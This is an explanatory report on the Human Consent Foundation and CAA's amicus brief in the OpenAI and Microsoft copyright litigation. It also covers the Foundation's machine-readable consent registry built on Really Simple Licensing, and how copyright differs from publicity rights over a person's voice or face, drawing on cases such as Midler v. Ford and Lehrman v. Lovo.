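# The Human Consent Foundation's Brief in the OpenAI Copyright Case

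## What was filed, by whom and in which lawsuit

On 30 October 2026 the Human Consent Foundation, the actor Cate Blanchett's nonprofit, filed an amicus brief in the federal copyright litigation against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. An amicus brief is a filing by someone outside a case to help the court decide it. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency (CAA) filed jointly with the Foundation, and a number of artists and artists' groups took part. AI companies copy enormous numbers of books, articles and other works to build their models. The coalition mainly disputes OpenAI and Microsoft's claim that licensing those works (getting permission from the rights holders, usually on terms and often for payment) is "impossible". Ray reported the challenge in *Cate Blanchett-Led Coalition Challenges OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Battle* (2026), which TheWrap published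 on the evening of the filing. This description of the brief is based on published reports and the Foundation's statements.

The Human Consent Foundation used to be called RSL Media. On its home page, *Protect Human Creativity*, it explains the change partly by saying "we are not a licensing organization". It runs a free registry where people record what AI may do with their work or identity, and it leaves licensing deals to others. It still has a stake in the outcome of the case, since a registry of permissions matters more if AI companies need permission.

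### Who joined the brief and who voiced support

Press reports give two different sets of names. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2026), attributes the brief to the Foundation and CAA and reports that Blanchett, the director Steven Soderbergh and the musician Nick Hexum joined it. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*, a story for Axios (Fischer, 2026), instead mentions Anne Hathaway, Bette Midler and Madonna, along with CAA and several coalitions of musical artists, voice actors and writers.

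The two lists are compatible because Hendrix and Fischer use different verbs. Hendrix writes that Blanchett, Soderbergh and Hexum "joined" the brief, which in court usage makes them amici, people who put the argument to the judge as their own. On the published evidence, they are signatories alongside the Foundation and CAA. Fischer writes that Hathaway, Midler and Madonna "voiced their support" for the New York Times in the brief, which could mean a quoted statement, a letter or a name on a list. Fischer does not specify, so their formal role is unclear.

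The Foundation's home page has a third list, which is easy to confuse with these two. It names George Clooney, Meryl Streep, Tom Hanks, Viola Davis, Helen Mirren and others as supporters of the Foundation, but nothing on the page connects them to the court filing. Of the people and groups Hendrix names, only Soderbergh and CAA are also on this list.

According to Ray's report, Blanchett contributed the principle that anyone who wants to use her face, voice or image should ask first. That principle concerns a person's likeness, while the lawsuits concern copied text. The coalition treats both as matters of "consent", although the law treats them separately.

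### The lawsuits

The litigation was three years old when the brief was filed. In September 2023 the Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, sued OpenAI over the use of authors' books in its large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its journalism. Other publishers brought similar suits. They include the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, and a group of eight local newspapers, among them the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post.

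In April 2025 a dozen of these cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan as a multidistrict litigation (MDL), an arrangement that gathers similar federal lawsuits before one judge for pretrial decisions. The Foundation's brief is on the docket that all the cases share, though press coverage tends to call the whole litigation the Times's case, and TheWrap describes the brief that way. The authors are suing as a proposed class whose members include George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. Stein had not certified the class as of 20 November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), a post for the group Authors Alliance. Until Stein does, the named authors cannot represent every writer in a similar position.

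The Times sued for copyright infringement, removal of copyright notices, unfair competition and trademark dilution. None of its claims concerns anyone's face or voice, and no one is suing as a performer. In April 2025, Stein dismissed some of the news plaintiffs' claims, including unfair competition, and allowed the main infringement claims to continue.

### Training, output and fair use

Stein's opinion that month in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, in the Southern District of New York, clearly describes the technology. Stein took the facts from the plaintiffs' complaints and assumed they were true, as a judge does at that point in a case. The opinion distinguishes two stages at which the companies may have used the plaintiffs' works.

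Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, by running it over large collections of text, images or sound. The developer first gathers the material. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI built one dataset from millions of links posted by Reddit users and also drew on Common Crawl, a third party's copy of much of the internet. The developer then stores copies of the articles in computer memory and encodes the text as numbers. It gives the model part of an article and adjusts the parameters so that the model correctly predicts the next word. Repeating this process over billions of written works produces a system that can write. Training raises a copyright question even if the finished model never repeats a sentence of the Times, because the developer has already made copies during training.

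Output is what a trained model produces in answer to a user. The plaintiffs allege that the models sometimes "regurgitate" long passages word for word. They also object to products that combine a model with a search engine and return long paraphrases of current articles, so that readers don't need to visit the publisher's site.

The parties have put numbers on both stages. OpenAI counts 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers count 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both figures could be right, since the first measures what users saw and the second what went into the model. In the authors' case, the plaintiffs' expert extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, whereas logs from Microsoft's Copilot assistant contained none for 202 titles, according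 to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software. These figures also measure different things, because the expert set out to extract passages, which most users never try to do.

OpenAI and Microsoft rely on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together:

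1. The purpose and character of the use: whether it is commercial, and whether it is transformative, meaning that the copying serves a new purpose or gives the work a new character.
2. The nature of the copied work: a novel generally gets stronger protection than a factual report.
3. The amount copied: how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market: how the copying affects sales of the work, or its value.

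The defendants put most weight on the first factor. According to Hendrix's summary, they argue that their models "learn" from the works rather than reproduce them. The publishers answer that this is unlicensed copying and that it yields products that compete with their own. That argument largely concerns the fourth factor. Microsoft has contested it with sales figures, according to which print sales of 125 of the authors' books fell more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot launched than before.

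The coalition's argument about licensing is also mainly relevant to the fourth factor. If AI companies could have bought licences, copying without them may have cost rights holders income from an existing or potential market. Whether the law should count such losses is disputed.

### The motions before the judge

On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling that a judge gives without a trial when no material fact is in real dispute. OpenAI, Microsoft, the authors and a group of five news organisations each filed a motion. According to the Authors Guild's (2026) description of its own motion, the authors want a ruling that the companies infringed copyright by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other. They also want Stein to reject the fair use defence.

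The news organisations later filed their opposition to the companies' motions. They argued that OpenAI and Microsoft envisage a world in which the two companies can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

Stein can decide the competing motions without picking an overall winner. He could rule for one side on training and the other on outputs, or find that important facts are still in dispute and leave them for a jury. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) suggested that a win for the Times could upend the AI industry's business models, and that a loss could weaken publishers' ability to control and charge for the use of their work.

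### What an amicus brief can do

Outsiders need the court's permission to file at this stage. Between 28 and 30 October, dozens of groups and individuals asked Stein for it, attaching the briefs they hoped to file. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) describes the contents as "arguments, not findings". An amicus can offer a legal argument that the parties neglected or explain how a ruling would affect people outside the case, but it cannot add a claim or seek damages. The judge may adopt its reasoning, reject it or never mention it.

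An amicus brief is also a weak way to prove a fact, because its statements aren't tested the way the parties' evidence is. In October, for example, Judge Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI's lawyers argued that its author had failed to disclose a conflict over funding. (The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion.) This matters for the Foundation and CAA because their claim that licensing is workable is largely factual. They can tell Stein how artists and agencies make deals, and why those deals might extend to AI, but the proof has to come mostly from the parties' evidence.

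Many others also filed amicus briefs. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*, published in the trade publication Publishing Perspectives, counted 52 by the 30 October deadline: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. On 6 November Stein accepted 56. Kang counts 29 of these for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight neutral, so three of the four additional briefs seem to have supported the plaintiffs and one the defendants. Kang thinks the total is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court.

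These tallies show who is interested in the case but are little help in predicting who will win. Many of the briefs addressed the same subject as the coalition's. Kang cites an issue-by-issue breakdown by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that itself filed for the defendants. It found that at least 44 of the 56 briefs discussed whether AI-generated works will swamp the market for human ones. Only the market for licences drew more comment.

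### Whether the brief takes a side

Reports differ on whether the brief takes a side. Fischer groups it with filings "siding with" the Times, and TheWrap's headline describes the coalition as challenging OpenAI. Hendrix reports that the Foundation and CAA filed without declaring a side and said they advocated no outcome, but adds that their argument about workable licences favours the plaintiffs.

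Hendrix's account is more exact than the other two and explains them. The coalition argues that licensing is possible, which the defendants deny. If it persuades Stein, that helps the plaintiffs, whatever the coalition's declared position. Hathaway, Midler and Madonna may well back the Times personally, even though the filers of their brief ask for no particular result. But Fischer reports that the briefs filed that Friday all back the Times's view that AI firms should not be allowed to train on publishers' material, and Hendrix's account doesn't support that. A filer can argue that licences are available without asking the judge to rule that training without one is illegal.

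Like the coalition, the law professor Matthew Sag formally supported neither party but clearly leaned toward one side, in his case OpenAI's. In the section headings of his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he calls the companies' training "profoundly transformative" and states that "content licensing at internet scale is impossible". The coalition takes the opposite position on licensing. OpenAI included Sag in a collection of excerpts from 20 filings that back fair use, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

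Some of the neutral filers partly agree with each side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

The reports do not explain why the coalition did not endorse the plaintiffs. CAA's competitor WME openly filed in support of them, so nothing generally prevents talent agencies from doing so. Perhaps the Foundation needs AI companies to consult its registry voluntarily and would rather not appear as their opponent in court.

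### What has happened since

On the day the coalition filed, OpenAI published its 20 excerpts in a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone" and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo notes that the post mentions no brief supporting the news plaintiffs. The post also does not quote the Foundation or CAA. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have responded publicly to the coalition's brief.

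The parties' own filings continued for some weeks. Microsoft submitted one on 23 November, and the next day the Authors Guild announced in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that the summary judgment briefing was complete. The next step is a hearing, after which Stein will decide. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a hearing date or a ruling.

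## How the Foundation turns consent into a machine-readable record

The Foundation uses "consent" to mean a choice that a person or rights holder makes in advance and publishes in a form that software can read. Consent usually follows a question, as when a surgeon explains an operation and the patient agrees or refuses. A developer that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone whose writing, face or voice is in them, so the Foundation has people state their choice once, beforehand, for the developer's software to look up.

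The format for these statements is the Human Consent Standard, and people make them in the Human Consent Registry.

### From RSL Media to the Human Consent Foundation

Blanchett campaigned on AI training before the organisation existed. In March 2025 she was one of more than 400 people in the entertainment industry who signed an open letter urging the White House not to weaken copyright for the benefit of AI companies. In January 2026 she backed "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a statement in which hundreds of artists accused technology companies of taking creative work without permission and called for licensing deals.

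The organisation began work on 12 May 2026 under the name RSL Media. Blanchett founded it with Nikki Hexum, its chief executive, and two technology executives, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther. Leeds used to run the search engine Ask.com, and Walther co-created RSS, a format websites use to publish feeds of new articles, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. In its launch announcement, RSL Media (2026) credited three co-authors of the standard: James Everingham, a former head of engineering at Instagram; the lawyer Jacqueline Sabec; and Francesca Amfitheatrof, a jewellery designer who has worked for Louis Vuitton and Tiffany. Amfitheatrof's involvement may explain why a standard about AI and creative work also covers jewellery and fashion design.

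CAA, the Music Artists Coalition (an advocacy group for musicians) and most of the film stars now listed as supporters backed the organisation from the first day.

"RSL" stands for Really Simple Licensing, an existing web standard. The Human Consent Foundation says it took its current name "to remove that connection", but the connection was close, and the technology still depends on RSL.

### Really Simple Licensing

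Leeds told the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, that RSL has two parts. One is an open standard that lets website owners state their terms in a form software can read. The other is the RSL Collective, which aims to license collectively, granting permission and collecting payment for many rights holders. It plans to offer AI companies a single licence, at a single price, for everything its members publish, but the licence was not yet active. Leeds put the membership at about 1,500 media organisations, including the Guardian and the Associated Press.

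Leeds and Walther led RSL before they co-founded RSL Media, so half of the Foundation's founders came from a project intended to sell licences. The two organisations are separate, according to *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*, a report from the German technology news site heise.

RSL works through robots.txt, a text file that lists where crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) may go on a website. The owner adds a line that points to a licence file, which lists what automated systems may do with the content at a given address or group of addresses. *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (Boyer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines separate terms for training a model, for feeding content into a model as it answers a question, and for ordinary search. A publisher can therefore allow search and refuse training, or it can charge. One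 example in the specification sets a price of 1.5 cents per crawl.

Under RSL, a narrow term overrides a broad one, so a site can permit training in general but forbid it for its articles. If the terms both permit and prohibit the same use, the prohibition applies. A crawler must check the terms again after 30 days, unless the publisher has set a different period.

All this depends on the content's web address, so if someone copies an article to another website, the terms don't go with it. The Human Consent Standard is meant to fix that. In *George Clooney, Tom Hanks, and Meryl Streep back new ‘Human Consent Standard’*, Roth's (2026) article for The Verge, Walther says that RSL usually covers content at a particular address, whereas the new standard covers the work or identity itself, "wherever it appears". That is a much more ambitious goal, because software would have to recognise a person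 rather than just read an address.

### What people can record

The standard offers three settings, "allowed", "allowed with terms" and "prohibited", which RSL Media compared to a traffic light. The terms can include credit, payment or limits on use. The Foundation also lists "permission" as a possible term, so "allowed with terms" may require only credit, or it may require asking first.

People can apply the settings in four areas:

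- Works: songs, films, books, screenplays, art, photographs and other creative works.
- Identity: a person's name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes.
- Characters: protected fictional characters, including their names, looks, voices and distinctive traits.
- Marks: logos, trademarks, jewellery and fashion designs, and other brand identifiers.

The areas overlap. Roth mentions that Taylor Swift has applied to trademark two soundbites, including one in which she says "Hey, it's Taylor". The clip records her voice, which belongs under identity, and it may also become a mark. Different laws apply to identity and marks, and different people can own the rights to each.

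The process has four steps. A person verifies their identity with the registry and declares their permissions. The registry encodes those permissions as signals that software can read. Finally, an AI system checks the registry before it uses the work or identity. The registrant and the Foundation can complete the first three steps, but the fourth depends on the AI companies.

### The launch in Brussels

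Blanchett launched the registry on 23 June 2026 at the European Parliament. According to Stanciuc's (2026) report for The Next Web, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*, the Bulgarian member Eva Maydell hosted the event and Soderbergh attended. Hexum said the organisation was proud to launch "with the European Parliament", but an event hosted by one member is not an endorsement by the institution.

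Only the identity area opened that day, which let an actor, for example, refuse an imitation of her voice. The launch release, reproduced by the Nelson Meers Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, as *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Protect Identity*, said that works, characters and marks would follow soon. This gap matters for the lawsuits against OpenAI, which concern books and articles, because a novelist could not use the registry at launch to refuse training on a novel. The Foundation's home page now invites people to set permissions for their "identity and creative works", but this does not settle whether the works area is now running, because RSL Media used almost the same words in May, before any part of the registry was open.

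Registration is free. People in the United States and the European Union could sign up at launch, according to Dellinger's (2026) Gizmodo article, *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*. The form asks for biographical details, such as name and profession, and an identifier, such as a website or social media account. The user then chooses a consent level and receives a Human Consent ID, which AI systems can look up. People with an agent, manager or guild can have requests sent to that representative, and everyone else can register directly.

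### A worked example

Take an invented voice actor, Maria Lopez. She doesn't mind AI systems using text about her, and she will let a company clone her voice if it pays. She does not want anyone to use her face. In the registry's terms, the text is allowed, the voice is allowed with terms and the face is prohibited. (Dellinger describes users choosing one consent level, so the form may not let people treat voice and face separately. The example assumes that it does.)

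A developer assembling training data has three files that involve Lopez: a magazine profile, an audiobook she narrated and a filmed interview. For each file, the software has to identify who is in it, find that person's record and compare the recorded choice with the planned use. It then has to keep the file, drop it or ask for terms.

Lopez's consent covers the profile, but the magazine or its writer may still hold the copyright in the article, which Lopez can't waive. The developer can't use the audiobook yet. The registry shows that Lopez wants payment, but the Foundation doesn't sell licences, so someone at the company has to contact her agent and agree a fee. Lopez's choices for the interview differ between picture and sound, so the developer must either discard it or remove the picture and pay for the sound.

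Another check is necessary once the model is in use. Suppose a customer asks a speech generator to read an advertisement in Maria Lopez's voice. The software would have to spot the name in the request, find her record and confirm that the company has a deal with her. If the customer instead uploads ten seconds of her speech and asks for more in the same voice, the software has no name to search for.

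### Where the check fails

The upload is one case of a general problem, which is that software can look up Lopez's choice in the registry only if it already knows that a file involves her. A fan might post a minute of the audiobook on a video site under the title "relaxing voice". Roth reports that AI systems can discover the standard through a website's robots.txt file, but the video site's file would have no line about Lopez. The software would have to recognise her voice to apply her choice.

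Voice recognition could do this in principle, but the registry would need a sample of every registered voice, and developers would have to compare those samples with every recording they collect. The same goes for faces. Dellinger already warns that registrants are giving a lot of personal data to a third party, and a central collection of voices and faces would be far more sensitive than a list of names and websites. Works are easier to recognise, since software can identify an exact copy of a song or film from its digital fingerprint.

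Names are a poor substitute for the Human Consent ID because many people share them. A developer that searched only for the name Maria Lopez might apply one woman's refusal to another who would have welcomed the work or, more seriously, treat one woman's permission as another's. The ID distinguishes them inside the registry, but a magazine profile written years ago does not contain it.

Timing is another limit. The registry opened almost three years after the Authors Guild sued OpenAI, so no developer could have consulted it before training the models that prompted that lawsuit. A refusal that Lopez records today also removes nothing from existing models. RSL's 30-day rule stops a crawler from relying on old terms indefinitely, but a developer may have copied the material and trained on it before the terms changed.

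An identity check can confirm that Lopez is who she says she is, but not that she owns the audiobook recording, which may belong to the publisher. If Lopez marks the recording as prohibited and the publisher marks it as allowed with terms, the developer has two contradictory records that both appear valid. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, notes that the handling of jointly owned works, works made for an employer and studio-owned characters "remains unspecified". The Foundation could take the cautious option and adopt RSL's rule that a prohibition takes precedence, but then anyone with a plausible claim could block everyone else's deal.

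The Foundation could address some of these problems by writing rules for rival claims and asking registrants for more identifying details. Recognising people in unlabelled material is harder and would take a great deal of work by the AI companies.

### Whether AI companies read it

Kevin Huvane, co-chairman of CAA, has praised the standard for giving artists "clear, enforceable control". The settings are clear, but there is little evidence that anyone can enforce them. The Foundation's home page describes AI systems checking the registry but does not name any AI developer whose systems do so, or give the number of people who have registered. The closest thing to support from the AI industry is a statement in the launch release by Scott Mann of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film. Mann praised the registry but did not say that Flawless would check it.

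RSL has had longer to win over AI companies, but RSL Standard's *The content rights standard for the Internet* lists no leading developer of AI models among its featured supporters. They are mostly publishers, online platforms and companies that deliver web traffic, such as Reddit, Yahoo and Cloudflare. A librarians' guide on the University of British Columbia's wiki states that no major AI firm had committed to RSL, and gives OpenAI and Google as examples.

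RSL 1.0 requires software to ignore any extension to the format that it does not recognise. If the Human Consent Standard reaches crawlers as such an extension, a company could comply fully with RSL and still miss every choice that people have registered.

AI companies also have other standards to choose from. Venable lists five competing schemes and warns that they could cause the fragmentation the Foundation wants to end. One is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Illyes and Thomson (2026), who work at Google and Mozilla, describe in a draft for that project how websites could attach usage preferences to their content. The standard would cover content that a website serves, not a person wherever she appears, so it would not help Lopez when a stranger posts her voice.

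### What the law adds

The standard is voluntary. According to Venable, it does not have the force of law and gives nobody a new ground to sue. A company that ignores a registered refusal is legally liable only if it also breaks a law, such as copyright law or a state law on the use of a person's voice or face.

A record could still help in such a case. Venable describes it as documented proof of what a person agreed to or refused. If a company cloned Lopez's voice without paying, she could show the court that she had publicly asked for payment.

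Her record would matter more if Congress passed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness. Venable suggests that failing to check the registry might then be evidence that a company knowingly disregarded someone's rights. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026, but it had not become law by June.

The European Union goes somewhat further for copyrighted works. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting copyright holders' machine-readable refusals. The Act does not mention the Foundation's registry, and this duty does not cover faces or voices, which the registry covered when it opened.

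### The Foundation's answer

Hexum's case for the registry starts with the claim that "AI can't respect rights it can't see". Everingham says information about rights is scattered across contracts, databases and private systems that AI companies cannot easily interpret. A company that wanted to honour every performer's wishes would currently struggle to find out what they were. A single place to check would save the company work and reduce its legal risk, and would also help performers who have no lawyer or agent.

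But the argument applies only to companies that want to comply. The RSL specification, by Boyer and colleagues, acknowledges that many automated agents disguise themselves or disregard access restrictions. Crawlers have been able to read those restrictions in a file for decades. Walther, one of the Foundation's founders, is an editor of the specification and so knows the problem well.

RSL's designers responded with optional tools that do not rely on goodwill. A website can require proof of a licence before it delivers a page, or encrypt a file and give the key only to licensees. The Foundation has no equivalent tools. It does not host Lopez's audiobook or interview, so it cannot withhold them.

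Venable expects responsible companies to consult the registry voluntarily, largely to protect their reputations, and thinks the backing of a big agency and famous actors could make this an industry norm. That is plausible for companies that need Hollywood's cooperation, such as those selling video or voice tools to studios, but less so for a developer that gathers text from the whole web. Such a developer may even have a reason to avoid the registry, because if it read a refusal and ignored it, it would find it harder to plead ignorance.

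Widespread adoption would not guarantee free choice either. Venable warns that studios and distributors could make broad AI permissions a condition of employment. Lopez might then change the setting for her face from "prohibited" to "allowed with terms" because she needed the job, and a developer checking the registry could not tell that this was her reason.

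## Copyright in a work and rights over a face or voice

According to Ray, Blanchett says in the coalition's brief that people who want to use her face, voice or image "ask me first". Judge Stein can't decide whether they have to, because the plaintiffs are suing over copies of books and journalism, and fair use, the defence he must rule on, applies only to copyright infringement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which supports OpenAI, defines the issue as whether training AI models on "written works" is fair use.

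Blanchett's rights over her voice would stay the same whoever wins the case. OpenAI would owe the Times and the authors damages or need licences from them if they won on every point, but even a complete win for OpenAI would not give it a right to imitate her. Whether she can stop an imitation depends on other laws, mostly those of individual US states.

### What each right covers

Copyright attaches to works. The right of publicity attaches to people, and lets them control commercial use of their identity.

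| | Copyright | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | An original work that someone has written down, filmed or otherwise recorded | A person's name, picture, voice and other recognisable features |
| Who holds it | The author or the author's employer, or whoever has bought the rights since | The person, and in some states the heirs |
| What infringes it | Copying the work without permission, unless an exception such as fair use applies | Using the person's identity commercially without permission |
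| Which law creates it | The federal Copyright Act | Mostly state law, which varies a good deal |

A single image can involve both copyright and rights over a person's face. A cereal company that wants to print a film still on its boxes needs permission from the film's owner, because it is copying the picture, and from the actor, because it is using her face to sell cereal.

With AI, copyright tends to matter as early as training, whereas a publicity claim usually requires that people can recognise the person in what the company publishes or sells. If a speech model has learned from ten thousand voices and sounds like none of them, probably no single speaker has a publicity claim. The Foundation wants more protection than that. Dellinger says AI systems can use the registry to check a person's identity settings before any part of her likeness goes into the training data.

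### Whose permission an actor's work requires

Take Maria Lopez again, the invented voice actor, and suppose that she now also works in film and has written a memoir.

The producer usually owns the copyright in the film. Lopez's contract will normally make her performance a "work made for hire", so the law treats the producer as its author. Even without such a contract, she would struggle to claim a copyright in her performance. The actor Cindy Lee Garcia tried to in Garcia v. Google, over her five-second appearance in an anti-Islamic video. The producer had misled her about the role and dubbed over her lines, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against her in 2015. A developer that wants to train a video model on Lopez's film therefore needs the producer's permission. Lopez has a say only if her own contract or her union's gives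 her one.

The script is the screenwriter's work, though on a studio production the studio generally owns it. Lopez has no copyright in the lines, even if her delivery made them famous.

Lopez is the author of the memoir and holds the copyright unless she has transferred it. But her publisher will have exclusive rights to many uses of the book, and an older contract may not make clear whether AI training is one of them. Of the items here, only the memoir resembles the works in Stein's case. If OpenAI copied it, Lopez might belong to the authors' proposed class as a writer.

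Lopez's audiobook of someone else's novel involves two copyrights, one in the text and one in the sound recording. The novelist or publisher controls the text, and the audiobook company usually owns the recording. A developer with permission from both can copy the file without asking her, and the right of publicity may not help her object. The rapper 50 Cent made a similar objection when he sued Rick Ross for using a sample of "In Da Club", a recording he did not own. In 2020 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that copyright law overrode 50 Cent's publicity claim because his complaint was really about the copying of a recording, which was a matter for the recording's owner.

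Nobody holds a copyright in Lopez's face. A photographer who takes her picture normally owns the copyright in it and can sue her for posting it. In 2019, a photographer sued the model Emily Ratajkowski for posting a picture of herself on Instagram. A developer needs the photographer's permission to copy a photograph of Lopez, unless fair use applies, and needs Lopez's permission to use her face in an advertisement or sell a recognisable replica of her.

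### The newspaper interview

Now suppose Lopez talks about her divorce and a childhood stammer in a newspaper interview, and a staff reporter writes it up. The newspaper owns the article and can license it for training along with the rest of its archive, and copyright law doesn't require anyone to ask Lopez.

Publishers do sell such licences. Georgetown University's *Ask a Professor* mentions deals that let OpenAI use content from the Atlantic, Vox Media and News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, to train its models and answer questions.

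Lopez might try to claim copyright in her own quoted words. When someone registers an interview, the US Copyright Office assumes that the interviewer and the interviewee each own what they said. Courts have been less receptive. In 1981 a federal judge in Virginia rejected the preacher Jerry Falwell's claim to copyright in an interview that Penthouse had published. The right of publicity doesn't help her much either, because it generally doesn't cover news reporting. If a model's output later mentions her stammer, it repeats a published fact, which nobody can own.

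The law has a good reason to work this way: if interviewees could veto later uses of an article, politicians could pull embarrassing interviews out of archives. But the rule makes the coalition's talk of "consent" ambiguous, because the newspaper has consented to training and Lopez has not. A win for the Times would strengthen the newspaper's position without giving Lopez anything. The same problem arises whenever an owner licenses a work over its creator's objections.

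### Midler v. Ford

Fischer lists Bette Midler among the stars voicing support in the coalition's brief. Midler won the best-known American case about an imitated voice. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted her to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. People who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing.

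Copyright could not help her, because the agency had a licence to use the song and had not copied her recording. In its 1988 decision on the appeal, the Ninth Circuit also ruled that nobody can copyright a voice itself, since its sounds are not "fixed" as a recording is. California's publicity statute did not help either, because it covered the use of a person's actual voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

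The judges nevertheless let Midler sue under California's common law, the rules that courts develop. They held that a company commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000 against the agency. In 1992 the same appeals court followed the Midler decision and upheld an award of more than $2 million to the singer Tom Waits over a sound-alike in a Doritos advertisement.

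Each of those conditions limits the rule, because a little-known narrator is not "widely known" and a developer may not have set out to imitate anyone. Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI shows why the second condition matters. According to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026), she turned down OpenAI's request to use her voice, and the company then released an assistant called Sky that sounded a lot like her. OpenAI withdrew the voice after her lawyers contacted the company, but maintained that it was another actor's natural voice. A court would therefore have had to decide whether the resemblance was deliberate.

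### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are working voice actors without Midler's fame. According to their complaint, strangers approached them through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. One paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for academic research. Another paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements and said the recordings would stay within his company. The buyers allegedly worked for Lovo, which sells software that reads text aloud in artificial voices.

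In 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

They sued in the Manhattan federal court where Stein sits. His colleague Oetken (2025) decided in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* which of their claims could go ahead, assuming that the complaint was true. He did not find Lovo liable for anything, but his opinion separates the two kinds of right unusually clearly.

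Sage can pursue her copyright claim over an investor presentation in which Lovo allegedly played part of her actual recording. The claim over the voice clones failed because the Copyright Act lets people imitate the sounds in a recording, however closely, as long as they don't copy the recording itself. Oetken saw no reason to treat AI differently from a human impersonator. He wrote that the actors were asking for copyright in "their voices qua voices", which the law does not give.

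The actors' claim over training also failed, because they alleged that Lovo had trained its model on their recordings but didn't explain what training is. They may be able to fix this. Oetken allowed them to try again using publicly available information, and pointed to Stein's opinion in the Times case as an example. He also left open whether Lovo's training was fair use. The training claim is the part of Lehrman that most resembles the litigation against OpenAI, and the actors could bring it only because they claimed copyright in their own recordings, which many performers could not do.

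They did better under New York's Civil Rights Law. Section 50 bars companies from using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and section 51 lets that person sue. The person need not be famous. Lovo mainly objected that because the legislature had amended the law in 2021 to cover digital replicas (computer-generated imitations) of dead people, it must have meant to leave out replicas of the living.

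Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under section 50. The actor Lindsay Lohan had brought that case over a video game, but she lost because the character wasn't recognisably her. The legislature therefore didn't need to add computer-generated images to the law, and Oetken thought the same reasoning applied to voices. He also found that giving the clones invented names didn't protect Lovo.

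The ruling was hard to predict. Six months earlier, HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) had described the actors as "undeterred by the statute's plain language", which suggests the firm's lawyers read section 50 much as Lovo did. Other judges could still read it that way, since one trial judge's opinion does not bind them.

Section 51 also gives people only one year to sue, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had publicised the clones well over a year before the suit. Oetken let the claim continue because the software keeps producing new clips, each of which might count as a new publication. The limit for copyright is three years from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it.

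### Digital replica laws and proposals

In New York, sections 50 and 51 protect the living, at least as Oetken reads them, and section 50-f covers digital replicas of dead performers. Since January 2025, another statute has restricted contracts that let a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. That might help Lopez if an employer included a broad AI clause in her contract.

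Other states have different rules. According to HHR Art Law, the Copyright Office concluded in July 2024 that many publicity laws are too narrow to cover every kind of digital replica, and that some protect only certain groups of people.

The April 2025 text of the NO FAKES Act would set something like a national minimum by giving everyone, famous or not, a right over realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. People could license that right but not sell it during their lifetime, and an adult's licence could last no more than ten years. Websites would have to remove unauthorised replicas once someone reported them. The bill covers making and distributing replicas, so it would not require a developer to get Lopez's permission before training on her film.

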